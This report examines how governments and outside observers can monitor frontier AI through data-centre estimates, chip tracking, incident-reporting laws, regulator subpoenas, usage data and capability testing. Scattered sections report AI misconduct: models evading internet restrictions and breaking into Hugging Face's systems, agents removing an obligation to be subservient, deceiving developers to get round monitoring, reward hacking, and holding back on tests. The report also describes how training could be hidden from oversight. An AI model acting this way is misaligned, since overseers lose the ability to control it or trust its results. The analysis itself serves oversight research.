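Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains where a figure like 946 megawatts comes from. Analysts first find a site through company announcements, local news or satellite images. While examining a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

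Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count fans, analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the type, number and size of the cooling units into cooling capacity. Analysts then divide that capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat to get IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit.

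Air-quality permits provide a separate check. American data centres normally need them for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the number and capacity of the generators. But companies change their plans, and the largest sites increasingly have much less backup power than they need at peak. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

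The specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of it. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

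Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably at ordinary sites that nobody has researched yet, but the database can't show how much of it is deliberately hidden.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because so few parties handle the chips. Tracking them has to start with an estimate of how many exist. Chipmakers don't consistently disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers them from revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and media reports. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Its estimates are most certain for Nvidia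 and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips.

Customs records can also show where chips were declared to be going, but that may not be their final destination, and customs categories generally group AI servers with other computers. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace because, as Barnett points out, they may be missing from the trade and financial records that investigators would use.

Cloud providers know more about how developers use the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those companies measure usage for billing, so reporting unusually large jobs to a government would be technically easy. Belfield suggests that auditors also receive anonymised usage reports and send cryptographic challenges to random chips.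 A chip that responded too slowly might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use, but nothing about the computation. A customer could still split a job among several providers so that none saw all of it.

### Inspecting the chips

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technical readiness of many such measures. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means that no working prototype exists or that important aspects are still undefined. The ratings don't account for political obstacles, which the measures rated "high" would probably face. The table uses these ratings where available.

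| Method | Readiness | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | In use | None for images; local authorities for permits |
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Chipmakers, distributors, customs services |
| Reports from cloud providers | No obvious technical obstacle | Cloud companies |
| Periodic inspection of data centres | High | Owners and host governments |
| Location tracking built into chips | Low | Chipmakers and owners |
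| Monitoring of workloads built into chips | Low | Chipmakers and owners |

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. They describe "compute accounting", in which the owner keeps a register of every job and inspectors rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This would be demanding at Colossus 2, where a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could take the whole site a day and a half. That is 5% of a month, so the owner would have to account for more than 95% of the site's chip-hours for the month.

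Hardware-based verification would let inspectors check chips remotely. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

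A more ambitious design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory so that inspectors could compare them with the declared job, and its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They also like the simpler idea of restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The connections could carry text to users but would be too slow for the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to see any code.

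### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). It also estimates that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to that rate as well. Growth in additions shows signs of slowing further, but these signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

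Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At constant utilisation, the time a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes at the largest site has therefore halved every seven months.

Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the comparison. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that in November 2026 the estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, was lowered from 184 to 170 megawatts. The site has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, so even a much larger error wouldn't change which is bigger. Comparing OpenAI with Google DeepMind is harder, partly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was estimated to be equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s and Google DeepMind's to about 1.58 million, but the 90%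 intervals overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

Even an exact figure for a company's total computing power would give only an upper limit on the compute used in its training runs. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models.

### Where the estimates fail

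A developer that wanted to avoid attention could spread a training run over several sites. At 35% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would need about 660 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Twenty such clusters working together would need 33 days, if communication between them caused no delay. Each cluster would draw about 7 megawatts, but Epoch AI generally includes only sites that will reach roughly 100 megawatts. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the data transfers such a run would require, though a competent adversary might disguise them.

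Some large facilities are hard to spot. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Military sites pose a different problem, because a government with no secret AI programme can't prove that to its rivals without letting them inside.

Outsiders can also easily miss compute used after pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of learning from text. Developers now have models attempt many problems and then train them on the results. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so if the trillion-parameter model produced 10¹³ tokens of attempts, that alone would add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. An outsider who knew only the amount of pre-training text would leave this out.

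Even a correct estimate of training compute becomes a poorer guide to capability as algorithms improve. At the rates Barnett cites, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today might take between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year. Newer models also don't always use more compute. *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard that draws on Epoch AI's data, gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out later. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

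Training compute also leaves out what happens when people run the finished model. Some models do better when they spend longer on a problem, so a user can get more capability without further training. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Watching the largest data centres would therefore reveal little about who was using a stolen model.

Belfield defends thresholds because governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Compute is a cruder measure of danger than capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. That seems a good reason for using compute to decide which models to examine, provided someone keeps the threshold up to date. The European threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming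 test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it.

The AI Act allows for cases where its compute threshold misclassifies a model. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has them. Both routes require someone to assess what the model can do.

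## Records supplied by developers, staff, users and statistical offices

An observing institution has to rely on other people's records to learn what an agent did during a test, or why a company judged a model safe to release, because satellite images and power figures can't show either. Those people made the records mostly for their own purposes, and they decide what to pass on and when. The delays in this table are rough judgements.

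| Channel | Who selects what the observer sees | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Legal disclosure | The developer, within legal categories | Days for incidents, months for risk summaries |
| Published incidents | The developer, or journalists and database editors | Days to months |
| Subpoenas and testimony | The regulator picks the questions, and the company searches for answers | Months, or longer until publication |
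| Disclosures by staff | The employee | Unpredictable |
| Usage data | The developer | Months |
| Surveys and official statistics | Statistical offices, and the people who respond | Weeks to more than a year |
| Traces in public text | Whoever publishes the documents, then the researcher | Days |

### What developers must report by law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of three similar state laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, use the same compute threshold as California, 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the duties in all three laws fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

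Under California's SB 53, a large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model when it is released. Every three months it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Governments have few other regular sources on internal use, so this may be the most valuable part of the law. But the state gets only the developer's summary of its own assessment. The developer can also choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to any change.

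The rules on incidents differ more. The New York rules in the table come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois rules from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty | First summary for lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation | 2027 |
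| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | By January 2029 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the code |

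In all three states, developers have only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The states share a narrow definition of what developers must report. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. (A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.)
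- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer whose weights are stolen therefore has nothing to report under the first heading until someone gets hurt, and by then the thief may have made many copies. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that result in actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

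The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably wouldn't have counted. Another OpenAI incident in 2026 is harder to classify. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If nobody was hurt, SB 53 would require a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about both points, and the developer's own lawyer makes the first decision.

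The European duty is broader. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day deadline also covers theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that relies on neither the code nor an official European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of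 complying.

The code also covers some of what outside estimates of compute miss. A developer must report to the AI Office on each model by the time it releases the model, and the report must include anything that materially changes the wider risks. The code's examples include designs that use compute more efficiently, techniques that make it easier to spread training over several sites, and signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder to read.

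However, the reporting rules may not cover internal use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But the code commits its signatories to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", so a developer could argue either way about whether the rules cover an unreleased agent. If the code covers such agents, the five-day rule might have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Australia, though the report would have gone to Brussels.

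None of these deadlines starts until the developer knows about an incident, which gives companies a reason not to look too hard. The code partly addresses this by requiring developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. That helps them find incidents that outsiders have noticed, but someone has to search the developer's logs to find the rest.

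The state penalties are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. But the AI Office has had its full powers of investigation and enforcement only since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL (2026), a Luxembourg business federation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in July made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

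The public will see little of what the states collect. All three exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from their freedom-of-information laws, and lawmakers will get anonymised totals once a year. An incident that a developer reports to Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in a total until January 2029. The public will learn more from the annual independent audits that Illinois requires from 2028, because developers must publish a redacted copy of each auditor's report.

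### What OpenAI chose to publish

Voluntary reports can include incidents that no law covers. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Six, published in September, were the first under a new framework for disclosing misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intended). One of the six involved removing an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026). A government would want to know about that as evidence of a disposition. Under the state laws, it would probably count only if it also involved deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

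Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June. Agents may have misbehaved more in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those months' logs first. Any count of reports depends on how thoroughly the company searches. If it finds 10% of 1,000 incidents one year and 40% of 500 the next, its reported total doubles from 100 to 200 while the true number halves. A government that punished the company for the rise would give it a reason to search less.

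The 19 cases are also a small selection. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that, by 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

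Dividing 19 by one of these numbers would be misleading because they count different things. One case can affect many organisations, and many episodes may be trivial. To judge what OpenAI left out, an observer would need to know how it chose the cases, and would ideally read a random sample of the rest. Even if a random sample of 300 episodes included no serious ones, the observer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of all episodes were serious. Out of 30,000 episodes, that could still mean almost 300 serious ones.

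### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Public incident databases draw mostly on the press. Editors of the AI Incident Database review published reports that people submit, while the OECD's incident monitor uses software to find news stories. Neither can include an incident that nobody has written about. By comparing two lists, however, researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing from both.

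Ecologists use the method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 are on both. The second list caught 12 of the first list's 40, or 30%. If it catches 30% of incidents in general, then its own 30 incidents are 30% of the total, which must be 100. As a formula, with n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number in common:

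N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the lists contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents appear on both lists. A standard version that corrects for small numbers gives a total of 97 incidents, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129.

The interval allows for chance but not for the bigger problem that some incidents are much easier to notice than others. An agent that breaks into a government website will probably reach both lists, while one that quietly deletes a small firm's files may reach neither. The conspicuous incidents increase the overlap and make both lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate is too low.

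The error can be large. Suppose there are really 200 incidents, 20 conspicuous and 180 obscure:

| | On the first list | On the second list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 conspicuous incidents | 16 | 12 | 16 × 12 ÷ 20 = 9.6 |
| 180 obscure incidents | 24 | 18 | 24 × 18 ÷ 180 = 2.4 |
| All 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The lists look the same as before, and the formula still gives 100, half the true number. If the observer can tell which incidents are conspicuous, it can estimate the size of each group separately and add the results. That gives 200 here, but in practice an estimate based on two or three shared incidents is very unstable.

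Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the lists describe the same incident so differently that nobody matches the entries, the overlap looks too small. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 133. Lists that cover different countries or languages also raise the estimate.

OpenAI's published cases and a press database would make a bad pair of lists, because reporters write up what OpenAI publishes and all 19 cases might appear in the database. The formula would then give a total equal to the length of the database, as if the database had missed nothing. A better second list would come from groups that don't learn about incidents from OpenAI, such as organisations that find intruders in their own logs, or a lab like Transluce that looks for traces on the open web. Even then, the estimate would cover only incidents that have some chance of reaching both lists.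 If an agent sabotages an experiment inside a company and leaves no trace outside, no comparison of outside lists will count it.

### Evidence that a regulator demands

A subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, lets an agency, rather than the developer, choose the topic. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation it had begun that summer. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The agency said that people at other AI companies had received such demands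 too.

The FTC is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive business practices, so Congress didn't have to pass an AI law here. Investigators can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff were writing to each other at the time, which no voluntary report is likely to allow. But investigators have little reason to ask about matters unrelated to consumer protection, such as how much AI research is done by AI systems.

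The company still searches its own records, and an investigator has to know enough to ask for the right ones. Testimony helps because people can answer questions about decisions that nobody wrote down. But staff who expect a subpoena may write less down, which would make the company's records less useful to everyone who relies on them.

Investigators normally keep evidence confidential unless they bring or settle a case, so the results may take a long time to reach anyone else. The FTC can also demand information for a general study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask five companies about their AI investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. A year is slow for this field, but such studies seem a better model for an observing institution, because the questions don't have to serve a prosecution.

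### What staff can disclose

An employee can report what the company has left out. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, or retaliate against them for doing so. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken this law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

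Large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was already introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out many potential witnesses. The first person to see an agent misbehave may well be a researcher who was using it to run experiments and has no formal responsibility for safety. California's general whistleblower law still applies to such people, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and much of what a government would want to hear about is dangerous but legal. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but that protection was removed before the vote.

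Illinois has nearly the same rules as California. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The EU's code is worded more broadly, covering "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks learned through work for the developer. But it lists the absence of retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than banning retaliation.

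A single staff disclosure backed by documents can prove a company's public statement false, but it can't show how common a problem is, because the people who come forward aren't a random sample of staff. Many employees own shares and would lose money if the company got into trouble, and others may have a grievance. Anonymity makes people more willing to speak but harder to question afterwards, so observers will often have to treat a disclosure as a reason to demand records, and base their findings on those records.

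### Usage data from developers

Developers publish more about their customers than about themselves. The customer data can be very detailed, since a company can use software to sort millions of conversations by topic.

Usage data can differ hugely from one product to another. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, and contrasted this with Anthropic's data, in which programming made up about a third of work-related conversations with Claude. Part of the gap arises because the ChatGPT figure includes messages unrelated to work. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in who uses each product. A labour ministry with only Anthropic's data would overestimate how much of people's AI use is programming, and one with only OpenAI's might miss how much programmers had come to depend on AI.

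A developer can see what a user asked and what the model answered, but usually not what the user did with the answer. A request to draft a contract looks the same whether the user sent the draft to a client or threw it away. The developer also decides which categories to publish and when to change them. An observer could reduce this second problem by agreeing on a fixed set of categories with several developers and asking each for the same table every quarter. The observer could then publish industry-wide totals without revealing any company's share.

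### Surveys, official statistics and young people's jobs

Statistical offices can choose their questions and samples without the developers' help. They can also be fairly quick. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. But each person answers for a whole firm and may not know what their colleagues use, and a firm where one accountant uses AI can give the same yes as a firm running a thousand agents.

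Governments' records of their own AI use have gaps too. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) points out that American agencies must publish inventories of their AI use, but that the requirement exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses. Government auditors have also found inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

Even good records can give different answers to what sounds like one question. In 2026 three groups studied whether AI was costing young people jobs:

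- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), at Stanford, reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.
- The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.
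- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Hiring can fall without any change in headcount, so the French results need not contradict each other. Suppose young people hold 1,000 jobs in an occupation, and each year 300 leave and employers hire 300 young replacements. Employers then cut hiring by 20%, to 240. If workers get nervous and only 240 leave, there are still 1,000 young people in the occupation. A researcher with headcounts would report no change, while one with hiring records would report a 20% fall, the figure that matters much more to people finishing university that year.

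The Stanford figure compares two groups, so it doesn't show how many jobs were lost. If young people's employment fell by 10% in exposed jobs and rose by 11% in others, the first group would end up 19% below the second (0.90 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 0.81). If the groups started out the same size, total employment would have risen slightly. This fits the first half of the paper's title.

The Canadian result shows why a study of only the jobs exposed to AI would have overstated AI's effect on hiring. If hiring also falls in jobs that AI barely touches, something else, such as a weak economy, must be causing at least part of the decline. But a general slump could also hide a smaller effect of AI, so a lack of broad evidence doesn't rule one out.

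The three studies cover different countries, so their results need not match. All are compatible with AI making it harder for young people to enter some occupations without having caused large job losses overall. This conclusion is useful to governments but tentative, because "exposed" describes what AI could do in an occupation, not what a given employer did with it. A firm that has never bought an AI product counts as exposed if it employs enough programmers. The most helpful new record would probably link each employer's actual use of AI to its hires and departures, broken down by age.

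### Traces in public documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan propose to detect governments' use of AI by looking for AI-assisted writing in documents that governments publish anyway, which an observer can do without anyone's permission. They open their paper with a similar inference from public information. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out that lithium was the fusion fuel in the newly developed hydrogen bomb.

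A pilot study published in July 2026 covered 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources. It used documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, as a baseline for those from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into passages and estimated what fraction of the text AI had written.

In 2021, the fractions were near zero in all ten sources. Atkinson and O'Bryan found that by 2026, four of the ten showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. With ten tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about half a false positive on average, so it is unlikely to explain four significant results.

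| Source | Average share of text flagged in 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the US military research agency | 8% | 0–20% |
| All Chinese sources | 7% | 2–12% |
| All American sources | 5% | 1–11% |

In China, signs of AI-written text were strongest close to policymaking, for example at the internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI. In the United States, they were concentrated in essays and publicity. There were none in the White House science office's releases or in the AI-related documents in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The White House result means very little, however, because the 2026 sample contained only five documents. Even if one in eight of the office's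 releases had AI-written passages, a random sample of five would include none of them about half the time.

The comparison between the countries is weak as well. The two overall intervals overlap almost completely, the documents are of different kinds, and Pangram has had little independent testing in Chinese. Pangram also helped to pay for the study. Independent evaluations rate Pangram as the strongest commercial detector, but someone who wants to hide AI use can rewrite the text. Detecting that a press officer polished a paragraph with AI also doesn't show how ministers or generals use AI.

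The method is cheap, and outsiders can repeat it. An observer could run it every month on a fixed list of sources, and could cover defence agencies that don't have to publish an inventory. Atkinson and O'Bryan wouldn't draw strong conclusions from a change in the scores alone. They would use it to decide where to look more closely, through interviews, procurement records or a comparison with what the agency has disclosed. They also advise against confident claims about single documents, since a false accusation could do real harm and a rising score could convince a rival government that it was falling behind.

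## Testing models for what they can do

Usage data and incident reports show what people have already done with a model. A government deciding whether a company may release a model also needs to know what that model could do for someone who tries harder or has worse intentions, and the only way to find out in advance is to test it.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes each step of a well-known evaluation of how well models complete long technical tasks without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) defined the evaluation's measure, the 50% time horizon, as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model usually finishes them much sooner.

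The suite METR released with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. To find out how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8) = 4).

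The next step is elicitation. Testers connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes back the results. They try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They keep these tasks separate from the main ones because choosing the scaffold that did best on the main tasks would partly reward luck.

The model gets six attempts at each main task. METR searches the attempts for reward hacks, in which a model earns the points without doing the work, and several people review the suspicious attempts. The runs should take about a day, but servers and tasks break, and the whole process takes at least a week or two.

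METR can now compare the model with people by fitting a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, h the model's horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls off, the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ).

With b = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. It publishes a figure once a model is public and it has an estimate it can vouch for, but it doesn't cover every model. In mid-2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR also warns that the professionals it times are new to each task, like a new hire. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so a five-hour horizon represents less than five hours of an experienced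 employee's work.

### A failed attempt gives only a lower bound

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have set up the test badly. A score therefore shows only that the model can do at least that well. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the score the best possible attempt would have achieved.

Nobody can measure the gap directly, because nobody knows what the best possible attempt is. But testers can change the set-up and see how much the score changes. The Decoder reported an Epoch AI study in which the same model scored between 74% and 80% on a set of hard science questions, depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 percentage points. When METR switched testing platforms, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 minutes on the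 same tasks.

Safeguards can widen the gap between a model's test score and its ability. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some of the questions in independent tests. Testers could count a refusal as a failure or let a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Some testers wanted a "pure" score for Fable 5's own ability, and others wanted a "practical" score that included refusals and fallbacks. A regulator worried about what customers might do through Anthropic's service should probably use the practical score. The pure score matters more to a regulator worried about theft of the model's weights, since a thief might be able to remove the safeguards.

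Testers who report that a model "can't" do something should describe what they tried, including the scaffold, the number of attempts and the budget. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers stopped too early. Even with a generous budget, testers will underestimate a model that recognises the test and holds back.

### No failures in 300 trials

Some evaluations test for things a model should never do, such as deleting a user's files without permission. Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without doing so. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%, the usual cut-off for ruling something out. The observer can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%, which would be 10,000 failures in a million uses. The same limit applies to a random sample of 300 episodes from a developer's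 logs.

If no trial fails, an observer can estimate the upper bound on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials. Lowering that bound to one failure in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

Repeated runs of the same task don't count as independent trials. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If the 300 trials were six runs each of 50 tasks, and the model nearly always did the same thing on a given task, the observer would have only about 50 independent trials. The bound would then be about 6%, or 60,000 failures in a million uses.

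The arithmetic also helps to explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. However many trials there are, the bound covers only uses that resemble them, and an attacker will look for uses that don't.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* points out that passing a medical exam doesn't show that a model can do a doctor's job, because the exam covers only a small part of that job.

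The 2025 study behind that statement reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, roughly half tested something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear, agreed definition. Only half gave reasons to think they measured what they were meant to. Of the benchmarks, 38% reused older tests or exams, which models may have memorised. Only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models, according to Briefly's *AI benchmarks hampered by bad science*, so many reported wins could be due to chance.

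A benchmark can work even if its designers haven't explained why, so these figures don't mean that half of all benchmarks are worthless. But a regulator who wants to rely on such a benchmark in a legal dispute would have to supply the missing explanation.

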